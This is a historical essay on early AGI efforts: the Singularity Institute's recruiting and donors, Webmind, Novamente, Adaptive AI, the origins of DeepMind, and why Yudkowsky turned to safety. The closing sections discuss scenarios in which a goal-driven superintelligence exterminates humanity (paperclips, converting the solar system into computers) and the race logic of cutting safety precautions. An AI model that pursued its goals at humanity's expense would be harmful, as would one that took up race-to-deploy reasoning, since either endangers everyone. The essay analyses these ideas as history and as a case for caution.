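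By then the institute depended on the kind of sacrifice Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid. Emerson thanked nine volunteers by name, including one who had made progress every week for eight weeks, and was raising money to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. Nine volunteers and two developers are within the range the 1,000-readers rule would give for a few thousand readers. But the institute needed people who could design a mind, and the rule only covered willingness to help.

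The programmer page was not the only reason the team was small. The institute was struggling to pay one researcher and could hardly have supported ten, and a skilled programmer would have had to join a project that had not started and might never start. In 2001 the institute had hoped to finish around 2008, but four years before that date it was still looking for what Emerson called "the core team".

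### One architect or several

In September 2005 Michael Wilson and Justin Corwin disagreed about whether building an AI took more than two people. If it didn't, a team of two was not a serious problem. The discussion began on a mailing list for would-be seed AI programmers. Corwin (2005) brought the dispute to SL4 in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, which quotes Wilson's argument at length.

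Wilson, who had worked in commercial software, doubted that a large team would help much. He thought an AGI was very hard to understand, extremely hard to explain, and difficult to split into parts for people to work on separately. He had tried to design one with others and found that "it just doesn't work for nontrivial designs", at least while the field was so young. He would not be surprised if the first AGI came from "one mad genius", perhaps with a team to carry out instructions and build the less important parts.

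Corwin thought the idea of the lone inventor was appealing, especially in America, but had no evidence behind it. He could not think of anyone who had produced both the new theories and the complex final design of an important part of the modern world. Although Google appeared to be two graduate students' simple idea, other people had designed its file system, its clusters of machines and the software that let it answer so quickly. Those systems had shaped what the company could become.

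He also thought people were too prone to error to work alone. A single designer could get stuck on a mistaken theory, avoid the dull problems or run out of ideas, with nobody there to notice. He did not want a team as large as a Microsoft department, but he expected several people to do important work on the core of the design.

The Google example does less damage to Wilson's argument than it seems to. Google needed many designers to become a huge company, but its founders had a working idea before those designers' systems existed. A seed AI was supposed to do much of the later engineering itself, so Wilson's architect would have to build something closer to the students' first search engine than to the finished company. Corwin could answer that even a first version of a mind would be too complicated for one person. Neither of them had a working AGI, so they could not settle the argument.

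Yudkowsky had agreed with Wilson in 2001 that AI was hard to divide up, but drew a different conclusion. If the work can't be divided, either one person must do all the thinking or everyone on the team must understand everything. Yudkowsky wanted the whole team to understand everything, which is why he set the standard so high. Corwin saw the schedule as another problem with relying on a lone architect. He thought it very unrealistic that one person could solve everything "in any kind of reasonable time-scale", and a target as early as 2008 left less time than most targets did.

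### From programmers to readers

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky told SL4 on 30 April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. That year he also published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of how evidence should change beliefs.

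Under the 2000 plan, people would read about the Singularity and some of them would help. A book on rationality would reach people who had no interest in the Singularity, and might teach them habits of thought useful for judging arguments about AI. Recruiting this way was much slower, because Yudkowsky had to write the material and readers had to absorb it before deciding whether to work on AI.

The book began as a long series of blog posts on rationality and AI, which Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and then for LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Someone familiar with the institute later explained that Yudkowsky, its main researcher, had spent several years on the two sites and the planned book partly to recruit a larger research team.

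The institute soon began to invite readers to meet and work together. In *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, it said it was finding out who was available, and suggested work on AI forecasts, academic papers and lessons in rationality. That summer, according to Salamon, 15 LessWrong users gathered with its support in a big house in Santa Clara, California. In 2000 Yudkowsky had expected even the institute's board to meet online, because its likely members were spread around the world. The summer group instead shared one building, as a tightly knit team would need to.

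In December 2009 Anna Salamon made the programme continuous and invited applications at any time. Her notice was almost the opposite of the programmer page. She told people to apply even if they doubted their ability, and to "Let us be the one to say 'no'", because losing a capable applicant was much worse than reading an extra application. She asked for an ability to get things done, a serious aspiration to rationality and a passion for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy was a bonus, as were management experience, social skills, legal training and being different from the typical LessWrong user.

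The work was also broader, as fellows could study decision theory, write papers on AI risk, improve the LessWrong wiki or help plan a popular book. Salamon limited research on AI's foundations to its "non-dangerous aspects", and the programming she mentioned was for non-AI projects. The institute paid for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but offered no other stipend. According to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, a 2010 notice, visits lasted from a week to three months. Other readers upvoted those who announced that they had applied, and one fellow published a diary of their stay.

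A short visit let both sides try each other out at low cost, and it required much less commitment than joining a team to build the last invention people would need to make. But because the visits were unpaid, they favoured people who could afford to take time off. Most of the suggested projects also would not bring the institute closer to a working AI in the next few years.

In 2011 a LessWrong user questioned whether the years of blogging had been worth it, since they had apparently not given the institute even one full-time researcher on Friendly AI. The user did think a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research because of the blogging. Someone who knew the institute's plans replied that very talented mathematicians and computer scientists were increasingly interested, and that several of them were taking doctorates in AI, but the institute did not have much of a core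 team or research programme for them to join. Yudkowsky was expected to return to research after finishing his book.

By this account, the complaint was fair, but the fault lay with the institute, which was not ready to employ the people the writing had attracted. Using Yudkowsky as the main recruiter also had a weakness, since the longer he spent attracting researchers, the less of a research programme there would be for them to join. Around the same time, he told an interviewer that after the book he would need at least a year to study mathematics, because he felt inadequate in it.

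Some people did come in through these routes. Luke Muehlhauser began as an intern, became a paid researcher and was then appointed to run the institute. He said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that, in one of his first projects as an intern, he spent more than a hundred hours helping to write its first strategic plan. LessWrong discussions of decision theory created a group of people strongly interested in the subject, some of whom became research associates of the institute. A doctoral student in philosophy who worked on existential risk reported that talking to the institute's staff had been a great help.

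These cases make the 2011 complaint look too narrow, because it counted only full-time Friendly AI researchers at one institute, and people also became managers, part-time associates and academics. The cases don't show that the writing was an efficient way to recruit, since nobody kept a list of everyone who read it, and some of these people might have found the field without it. Recruitment failed to serve its original purpose of building an AI by about 2008, because most of the new recruits arrived after that date.

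By 2012 the institute wanted mathematicians more than programmers. According to *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, much of the work on Friendly AI required new mathematics. The institute sought young people because it thought they were more open to radical ideas, less tied to careers and status, and better at new mathematics. One of its best recruiting tools was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which was surprisingly popular in mathematics departments. The institute also planned to spend about $30,000 running SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability, which would include no classes on existential risk.

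One reader feared that sending free books to gifted students would make the institute look like a group of cranks. Another pointed out that good mathematics camps already existed and had more money and experience. Age was also in dispute. One reader cited a 1988 review in which mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties, but then recalled citing other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. The institute replied that it was not closed to older people.

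The most relevant objection was that AGI might be decades away. Young people would have aged by the time it arrived, and the institute might want an established mathematician who became interested at forty. But the institute's plan to recruit young people also made more sense if there was plenty of time. A sixteen-year-old who attended SPARC in 2012 would probably not finish a doctorate until the early 2020s. This does not prove that the institute had adopted a later forecast, since it did not cite a date among its reasons for recruiting the young. Still, an organisation that expected to start coding within a few years would have had little use for high-school students.

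The institute was still only preparing for a research team. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, from June 2012, it said it wanted to attract and develop trustworthy, altruistic and extremely intelligent people, whom it called "superhero mathematicians". It argued that this would be worthwhile even if someone else eventually hosted the team.

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Yudkowsky whether his research was meant both to be useful in itself and to attract the right community. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky replied, "I guess so." He had never had much hope of handing safety results to a random AGI project "30 years from now", and thought the people building the AI would have to care about the problem from the start. Thirty years was only an example, but in 2001 he had given a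 range that ended in 2020.

### College, jobs, mortgages and retirement

Yudkowsky made the largest documented commitment. He called building the AI his life goal in *Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), and in the plan six months later he promised to spend his life bringing about the future it described. He did not go to college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. No statement from the time gives his early dates for the Singularity as the reason.

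Yudkowsky's well-known forecast of a singularity in 2008 is unlikely to explain why he didn't go to college. He was twenty in July 2000, so he reached the usual age for starting college in about 1997 or 1998. The date he had published by then was 2021, which left time for a degree and some twenty years of work. He adopted the 2008 date only around the beginning of 2001, after he had made the decision. Even with the later date, he might have felt that the work was too urgent to wait.

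His remark about Social Security is better evidence because he made it in January 2001, while explaining his dates. It links his expectations to his sense of urgency, but it was not a decision about retirement savings. He could also have made the remark without expecting an early Singularity. He would not turn 65 until the mid-2040s, so someone his age who expected the Singularity in 2035 could also have dismissed a pension.

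Fehlinger joked about his mortgage and retirement when he heard the new date. He had more reason to think about them, since he would be about 56 in 2008. But he doubted the forecast and did not mention changing his finances. In the same message, he predicted that his office would have a faster computer network by 2008, so he evidently expected to be working then.

The date did influence how he spent his spare time. He had read earlier predictions of superhuman successors, but some of them were set a million years in the future. Yudkowsky's articles excited him because, with some luck, it might all happen within his own lifetime, so he tried to interest his friends and colleagues. This is his recollection in 2001 of events in 1997, and he was responding to a predicted date of about 2035, not 2008.

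For most people who worked with the institute, the surviving explanations give no date for the Singularity. Michael Anissimov volunteered for two years before he became advocacy director in April 2004, and Emerson described him as committed and thoughtful. In a personal statement on MIRI's website, a biochemistry graduate cited the potentially grave ethical consequences of nanotechnology and AI as their motive. The writer had worked in several laboratories, served in the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan and taken part in both SL4 and Overcoming Bias. Salamon invited visiting fellows to "consider long term life paths", advice that would make little sense for people who expected the world to change completely in a year or two.

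A twenty-year-old mathematics student replied to the 2012 recruiting post, asking what to study and how to find out whether they could become a researcher. They already wanted to reduce the risk from AI and said they were not yet settled in a career. Again, they did not say when they expected AI to arrive, and someone can choose such a career because the danger seems great, even if it seems distant.

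Yudkowsky's account of Java is the clearest explanation in hindsight. He recalled expecting to begin coding within a few years, but the choice concerned a project, not his private life. Mailing lists and recruitment notices are poor sources on people who quietly saved less or turned down a promotion, so the lack of such stories does not mean that nobody did. Most recorded choices were to write, volunteer or visit for a few months, which people could do without giving up their mortgages or jobs.

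## Who paid for the attempts to build such an AI?

Donors paid for the Singularity Institute, while investors and customers paid for most of the companies with similar hopes. Investors gave far more, but they wanted products, and making products took time away from building an AI. Much of the early money came from people who knew the founders, and the dot-com boom made it easier to raise. There is little evidence that predicting an early Singularity persuaded many people to pay or discouraged many from doing so.

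### The Singularity Institute's donors

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky guessed that the institute would need about $100,000 to start and that $300,000 would last three years. He thought grants from private foundations might be the best hope at first. He wanted the Singularity to later become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires, who would then provide most of the money. He did not count on small donors, because even institutions that ask for small gifts typically get 80 per cent of their funding from a few large ones. He published the plan in January 2000. Technology shares peaked two months later and had begun to fall by the time the institute opened in July.

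The first money came from two of the three founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute began accepting donations on 8 April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status.

The institute raised little in the next few years. In *SIAI—An Examination*, a LessWrong user who was deciding whether to donate went through its tax filings. For 2002, 2003 and 2004, the institute had filed a short form that American charities could then use only if they took in less than $100,000 a year and held less than $250,000 in assets. So its income in each of those years was below the $100,000 a year in the plan's three-year budget, and less than a thousandth of the $100 million a year that Yudkowsky had once wanted. In all three years the institute paid him grants for work on AI.

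Emerson's donor list for March and April 2004 included one gift of $7,000, from Edwin Evans, and another of $1,200. Two people gave $200 each, and five others gave between $10 and $150 a month. That comes to about $9,200 for the two months, or some $55,000 a year if the pace was typical. The two largest gifts made up nearly 90 per cent of the total, so Yudkowsky was right that a few donors would matter most, though the institute had not yet found its millionaire donors.

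Emerson was also trying to arrange a matching campaign to fund Yudkowsky's subsistence salary. He wanted major donors to pledge a total of $10,000. The institute would then have 90 days to raise another $10,000 from everyone else. When he wrote, he had one pledge of $2,000, from someone who already gave $150 a month.

Emerson argued that greater intelligence would make other problems, such as Alzheimer's disease and AIDS, much easier to solve, and called gifts to the institute "rational philanthropy". He did not give donors a date for the Singularity, but his news that the institute could begin to form its team may have made them feel that their money would soon have an effect.

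In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. That December, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began matching donations, up to a total of $100,000. The campaign ran until 19 February 2006 and reached the limit, which made it ten times as large as the one Emerson had planned. Thiel was the kind of donor Yudkowsky had hoped for, but he made his first large contribution in the last days of 2005, the year by which Yudkowsky had preferred to have the AI finished.

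Thiel continued to fund the institute. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, he joined its advisory board, provided half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007, and eventually gave more than $1.6 million through his foundation. In early 2011 the institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was between a third and a half of its income. It was spending about $500,000 a year, and Yudkowsky's salary had risen to about $80,000.

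Live Forever Club describes Thiel as believing that a Singularity is important and desirable, but does not say when he expected one. He may have come to the institute because it was now nearby, or because he knew people who supported it. The institute's early dates for a Singularity evidently did not put off Thiel or Evans. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists Evans among its major donors, long after the 2008 date passed.

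### Three companies with similar hopes

Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss also wanted to build a general intelligence within a few years, but they worked through companies. Goertzel ran Webmind and then Novamente, and Voss ran Adaptive AI. Both men said more about the sources of their funding than about the amount.

| Company | Date for its AI | Money | Staff | Products | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
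| Webmind, founded 1997 | Mid-2002 | Family, friends, newspaper readers and venture capital | 130 at its peak, with an AI team of 45 | Market prediction, document sorting and search | Closed in April 2001 |
| Novamente, active from 2001 | About 2012, with enough funding | Consulting | Three people full-time on the AI in early 2007 | Software for biology and language processing | Design about 40 per cent built in 2007 |
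| Adaptive AI, founded 2001 | Late 2008 to late 2011 | No total known; early recruits took most of their pay in shares | One or two hires sought in 2002, up to 20 or 30 in 2005 | Automated telephone calls | First engine finished in 2008, after which general AI research almost stopped |

### Webmind and the dot-com boom

Webmind began as Intelligenesis, which Goertzel founded with Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst. She had found his writing online, including an article about a "global brain", an intelligence that he expected to emerge from the world's computer networks. Goertzel thought a program that could read and understand the Internet would help bring it about. The reporter John Rogers described the company as a chance to test Goertzel's ideas on Wall Street.

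Goertzel pictured a mind as many small programs, or agents, that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. Some would find loose associations between ideas, and others would reason with them. A process modelled on evolution would produce new concepts for the reasoning agents to evaluate. At first he hoped that a small number of agents would be enough, but he soon concluded from experiments that he needed billions, spread over many machines.

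A week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) described in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* how he had funded it. In early 1998 Pazer's family provided enough money for a few months. A friend then introduced Goertzel to a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, and wealthy readers of the columnist's article provided enough money for about another six months. When that ran low, the same friend made a large loan, which lasted until a small Chicago venture-capital firm invested. One of the firm's partners was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law. In mid-1999 Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS, became chief executive and invested a substantial sum. His friends and associates later invested too.

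Apart from the newspaper's readers, nearly all these people came to Webmind through someone the founders knew. Goertzel thought only a few of them understood how difficult the task was. Most invested, he wrote, because "we looked like really smart people doing really cool stuff" in the middle of the Internet boom. A partner at the Chicago firm promoted Webmind to others as the best "cocktail party investment" they would ever see. They would be extremely rich if it succeeded and could tell people about an interesting swindle if it failed, a pitch that hardly depended on when the AI would be delivered.

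Goertzel repeatedly underestimated how long the AI would take. During 1998 he found that it was taking longer than he had projected, partly because he had no experience of large software projects. In 1999 he thought real intelligence was "just around the corner", but the growing complexity of the agents was straining the program, and the team decided to rewrite its core. By the end of 2000 he again believed he was almost there. Early in 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first to combine all the parts. It ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and because each experiment was slow, the team could not try enough combinations to find good ones. When Webmind announced that it would probably go bankrupt, it still said the engine had been due in mid-2002.

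This optimism led the company to take less money than it could have. In early 1999 its venture capitalists wanted to invest more than the founders wanted to accept, so that the company would have a reserve. The founders expected revenue soon and thought they could easily raise more. Goertzel had misjudged sales as well as how long the AI would take. He later wished he had asked for five years of funding, as companies designing new computer chips sometimes did, and believed he could have found it in 1998 if he had known more about business.

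Webmind had only months of money at a time, so it needed a product to sell. In a press release about Siciliano's appointment, Intelligenesis quoted Goertzel as saying that its products had to focus on finance for the moment while work on the core AI continued. The first product, the Market Predictor, combined news reports with price data to forecast the markets. Goertzel reported good results in tests but found it almost impossible to convince buyers, who had met too many frauds and clever people fooling themselves. The company then developed software to sort documents into categories. This also sold slowly, although Goertzel put its accuracy at 98 per cent, against 40 to 60 per cent for competing products.

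The AI contributed little to these products. It was too slow to run inside most of them, so the team had it produce rules relating words and concepts for simpler programs to use. Goertzel admitted that the researchers had never clearly explained to the sales staff what their code could do. He also thought creative research was inevitably inefficient, because researchers have to try things that may fail, while a business needs each person's work to bring in money.

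In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to make a large investment, but after eight months of negotiation it suddenly withdrew. Siciliano's friends lined up more money, but much of it fell through when the press reported a minor scandal about one of the investors. By then many of the dot-com companies that might have bought Webmind's software were laying off staff. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, six days before the Singularity Institute began to accept donations. Staff at the Brazilian office, which once had 60 employees, learned by email that it was their last day.

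Goertzel blamed Webmind's failure on bad luck, poor marketing and slow sales. He conceded that a machine able to hold an intelligent conversation by early 1999 would have saved Webmind, but thought the company could have survived without one. He cited Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by encoding everything a ten-year-old knows. It had been running since 1984 and still had funding, though it had not produced a thinking machine. Cyc shows that a slow AI project can survive if its backers are patient, but Webmind's backers were mostly betting on a boom, and many ran short of money or confidence when it ended.

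Goertzel had less reason to describe the AI as three-quarters finished. The remaining work included making the system much faster, finding the right settings and teaching it, and nobody knew whether it would learn. He compared the engineers to people who had built a rocket and only needed to attach the nose cone. But rocket engineers can test parts against known physics, and his team had no comparable way to tell how much of a mind it had built.

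### Novamente and the ten-year argument

After Webmind collapsed, a few Americans and more than thirty Brazilians stayed together, hoping to form successor companies, and many of them worked unpaid. In June 2001 Goertzel sought start-up money from investors for a firm that would sell software for analysing gene and protein data and later expand into other biological data. He said in *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel 2001) that the firm already had about a dozen former Webmind staff. In the same appeal he asked for donations to a "Real AI Institute" and said even small ones might help.

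According to Wikipedia's *Ben Goertzel*, the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier later convicted of sex offences, gave Goertzel $100,000 for AGI research that year. The article calls Goertzel an associate of Epstein's, so this money may also have come through a personal connection. The grant was larger than the Singularity Institute's income in any year from 2002 to 2004.

Novamente, the company where Goertzel continued his AI work, earned most of its income from consulting. Goertzel (2007) wrote that the AI had been "a kind of spare-time background project" since 2001, and that three people had only recently begun working on it full-time. Novamente's customers, which included the National Institutes of Health and a US Army intelligence command, wanted fairly simple tools for finding patterns or analysing language. None had been willing to fund the long work of building a system that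 could understand itself.

The team was teaching its AI in a simulated three-dimensional world, because that was cheaper than a robot and easier for people in different countries to share. A human teacher controlled one figure, and the AI controlled another. They played fetch. The teacher also hid objects to see whether the AI remembered that they still existed. Goertzel wanted the system to learn from experience as a baby does, and thought the team could finish it in five years if he got enough funding and everything went right.

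Goertzel had made the general case in 2006, in a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". He explained soon afterwards that researchers could build a general intelligence in two ways. They could copy the workings of the brain, which he considered the safer method because the brain shows that intelligence is possible. But they knew too little about higher thought, and he expected this to take until about 2040. Or they could take ideas from cognitive science and design the system as software. This was riskier, since the designs might fail or the designers might not be clever enough, but they would not have to wait for neuroscience. He thought the second method could succeed by 2020, or much sooner, if someone paid for a concerted effort.

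The argument gives a good reason to think that the software method could be faster than copying the brain, but it does not establish that it would take ten years. To reach that estimate, Goertzel had to assume that his design, or one like it, would work and that lack of money was the main obstacle. Webmind was the closest there had been to a test, and its team of 45 had not built such an AI in about three years, although Goertzel could reply that they had spent much of that time learning what not to do. The researchers surveyed at AGI-09 did not share his confidence in what more money could achieve.

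Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* (2007) noted that Goertzel, as the head of an AI company, "probably has a vested interest" in claiming that a huge effort could produce general AI in under a decade, though the blogger did not feel qualified to judge the claim. Goertzel had spent six years on the project with little money, which suggests that he believed his forecast. The short timeline gave investors a reason to fund the project, but it also gave them a reason to doubt him.

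The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel told a conference that year he now had just seven years left. He added the old condition that it would take ten years only "if we really tried". But if nobody had yet begun that effort, the wait should still have been ten years. He may have been joking, but when people count down to a conditional date, they can easily forget the condition.

In 2001 Goertzel called Webmind's AI three-quarters finished. In 2007 he put Novamente's at about 40 per cent, and *What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel 2010) again gave about 40 per cent for his current design, which he described as the same one he had been refining since about 1996. The drop after 2001 makes sense, because the team was writing a new program. The figure may have stayed the same between 2007 and 2010 because work had almost stopped, or because the design was growing as fast as the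 team could build it. In either case, a customer or investor could not have used the percentage to predict when he would finish.

Goertzel's two companies also allow a rough comparison between the effects of a promised date and of the market. He promised results within a few years in both 1999 and 2007. During the boom, investors wanted to give him more money than he would take, and afterwards he had three full-time staff. Since the promises were similar, they can't explain most of the difference. The end of the boom probably does, although by 2007 investors could also hold one bankruptcy and several missed dates against him.

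### Adaptive AI and the pull of narrow products

Voss had more business experience than the others. According to Singularity Weblog's *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, he sold his interest in an earlier company in 1993, after it had grown to several hundred employees and listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. He then spent years studying intelligence before starting Adaptive AI in 2001. The sale may have paid for some of this, but he did not say so in his recruitment notices.

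The company still had little cash for staff. In *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss (2002) sought one or two people to move to full-time work in Los Angeles, paid mostly in "equity and satisfaction". A share in the company would be worth a fortune if the company built a general intelligence, so someone who believed this would happen soon had more reason to accept. This was probably the most direct way such a belief could fund AI research, since employees were in effect investing their wages. There is no record of how many people accepted or what they expected.

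By April 2005 the company had spent more than three years on a prototype and was moving to full-scale development. It was looking for a technical chief to hire and manage as many as 20 to 30 engineers and scientists. *Job* (Dienes, 2005), the notice for the position, described a plan to spend several years making a general "AGI engine". The engine would have no particular commercial use itself, but others could build commercial products on it. This was the opposite of Webmind's approach, which was to sell products while the engine was unfinished.

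That December, Voss told a conference on the law of artificial persons that AGI required no new fundamental technology. He expected AGI in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six, which meant between late 2008 and late 2011 (Voss 2006). He therefore called the legal questions urgent.

The company finished an engine in 2008, but it was not the machine Voss had described, which would have been far better than people at reasoning and solving problems. He used the engine to launch Smart Action, which automated telephone calls. He later said that selling the technology had helped to validate his approach but had shifted all the attention to what customers wanted. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said in Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*.

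He therefore separated the two in 2014 by forming a new company, AGI Innovations, which raised $4 million and began a 30-month project to design the next engine. Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22* describes how he used the success of the call business to help fund this research, because he had found "tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow". Customers of a company that sells one useful skill will pay to improve that skill, but few will pay for skills they don't need. The early years of Webmind and Novamente fit this account.

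Voss's project was the most successful of the three as a business. According to Voss in *The Secret is Out*, the commercial version brought in more than $100 million from companies, and he returned to pure AGI work in late 2024, at least thirteen years after the end of his 2005 projection. His customers had paid for a telephone service, so they had no reason to leave when the date passed.

### From Webmind to DeepMind

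Some people moved between these projects, and between companies and charities. Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research while also running Novamente and a biology software firm, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*. Donors and investors were therefore sometimes supporting the same person's work.

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who worked for Goertzel at Webmind, made the most successful move. After Webmind failed, he took a doctorate in Switzerland on the theory of machine intelligence. He then worked at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former designer of computer games. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, an entrepreneur. They wanted to build a general intelligence, as Webmind had, but they spent their first years mainly on research and had investors who were prepared to wait. Google bought the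 company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, which gave it a backer that could pay for research on a scale Goertzel never had.

Legg and Hassabis met Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Yudkowsky had hoped that Silicon Valley money would pay for the institute's own AI, but the institute instead helped Legg and Hassabis find some of it for their company. Thiel invested even though Legg thought the company's goal was probably almost twenty years away. Legg's expected date was still 2028, and Futurism's *Matter of Time* reports that he gave even odds on it more than a decade later.

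## Why did the Singularity Institute put safety before speed?

The Singularity Institute put safety first mainly because Yudkowsky changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do. In 2000 he expected it to work out the right morality by itself, so his main fear was that it would come too late. By 2003 he thought it would pursue whatever goals its design gave it, and that the first team to build one could therefore kill everybody. The institute also lacked the money and staff to start building one, so it gave up little by being cautious.

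### When delay was the main danger

In August 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter and others how he had chosen his priorities. He first imagined the future without his intervention, which held nanotechnological war, then AI, then uploading. AI was the first of these that he wanted, so he tried to bring it forward. That December he admitted that nobody knew what would come after AI, but thought it was "probably better" than relying on human minds until they blew themselves up.

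In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky put the world's death rate at 150,000 people a day and expected the Singularity to stop these deaths. At that rate, each year of delay would mean about 55 million deaths, even without a war.

Yudkowsky saw no comparable danger in the AI itself, because he thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover morality. In March 1999 he wrote that with enough superintelligence, he and another list member would reach the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". In August he said it was not his job to care whether AIs replaced people, since the first superintelligences would know better than he did. At that point he regarded designing an AI's morality as interference. He promised to oppose anyone who tried to program an AI to cause human extinction, and equally anyone who tried to program in the laws from Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid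 robots to harm people.

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind this view in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an autobiographical essay from 2008. In 1997 he had started from the question of whether life has a meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, and building a superintelligence makes nothing better or worse. The decision to build one therefore depended only on the case in which life has a meaning. He thought people needed a superintelligence to find that meaning, because philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, he concluded, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right or wrong.

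This leaves out a third possibility, that people have good reasons to want to live but a machine could understand those reasons without caring about them. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. In the August 1999 exchange, den Otter had argued that even if he was wrong about what would rationally motivate a superintelligence, there could be "a billion other reasons" for one to harm people. Yudkowsky quoted the remark in his reply, so he knew of this kind of worry early, but his theory gave him a reason to dismiss it.

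### Friendly AI as a precaution

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with a fairly small problem. He thought some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. They would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, and he hated the idea of people fighting over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably rather not die. Atkins was helping out of altruism, and Yudkowsky felt obliged not to make him regret it. Yudkowsky therefore began to work out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality.

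When the institute received its tax exemption in April 2001, Yudkowsky listed Friendly AI among the institute's subjects in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* and said it was starting to promote the idea to other AI projects. Two months later he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which was almost as long as a book. He defined Friendly AI as the study of how to produce actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such an AI might become far more intelligent than its designers. They could not rely on it staying stupid or believing something false, and he thought it prudent to assume that they could not restrain it by force.

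The programmers also could not list the right action for every situation. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would find out which side was safer and send the cars there. Ideally, it would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that meant.

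In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he still thought of this work as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. What he wrote in 2001 sounds more serious, because he said the future of humanity was at stake. The two accounts are compatible if he recognised the stakes but did not expect to lose. He discussed an example in which someone asks an AI to solve a mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computers, exterminating humanity in the process. He answered that everyone who hears the story knows this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might need no design compromises.

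He also recalled that he still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. Documents from 2001 support this, because the institute launched Flare a month after the book and hoped to finish its AI around 2008. In 2008 he described giving up the open-source AI project as the one large change he made to his strategy once he accepted that AI could be dangerous. But in his earlier note on the plan, he had attributed that change to a better understanding of seed AI and had not mentioned safety, so the move to a private team is weak evidence that he had already become cautious.

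### Why coming first could be a loss

In 2002 Yudkowsky was comparing natural selection, which tries variations blindly, with human intelligence, which can look ahead. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how a science-fiction story he was writing gave him a third case, a physical effect that made a particular outcome happen by constraining the earlier events that led to it. The effect had no mind and did not evolve, but like the other two it steered the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

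An AI of this kind has a model that predicts which actions lead to which outcomes, and a utility function that scores the outcomes. It chooses the action it expects to score highest. A better model helps the AI achieve higher scores, but does not change which outcomes score highly. If paperclips scored highly, the AI could understand human morality perfectly and still turn everything within reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity to make generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

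A reader called Roko objected that not every mind works like this, and that a mind that modifies itself need not become an optimization process. That is a reasonable objection to treating all intelligence this way, but the case for caution only requires that some of the AIs people might build would have harmful goals, and that their builders could not tell in advance.

The insight also changed how Yudkowsky thought about rivals. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he decided to stop in late 2002. Until then he had argued that a team that delayed to work on safety would lose to one that didn't care. He now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", because the most careful project in the world could still be careless enough to kill everyone. Nanotechnology was still dangerous, but an AI that killed people would not protect them from it. He concluded that he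 should not proceed until he knew positively that doing so was safe.

This conclusion depends on each project's chances of being safe and of coming first, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a rival's AI has a 1 per cent chance of being safe. A rushed AI has a 10 per cent chance and will certainly come first, while a careful one has a 90 per cent chance of being safe but only an even chance of coming first. Rushing gives a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, and taking care gives about 45 per cent. But if the careful team has only one chance in twenty of coming first, taking care gives about 5 per cent, and rushing is better. Yudkowsky argued that a rushed project had practically no chance of being safe, and he compared people who hoped otherwise to people who expect to win the lottery. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman thought it was not wrong in principle to cut precautions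 to beat a more reckless rival, but that people went wrong when they used the argument in a biased way.

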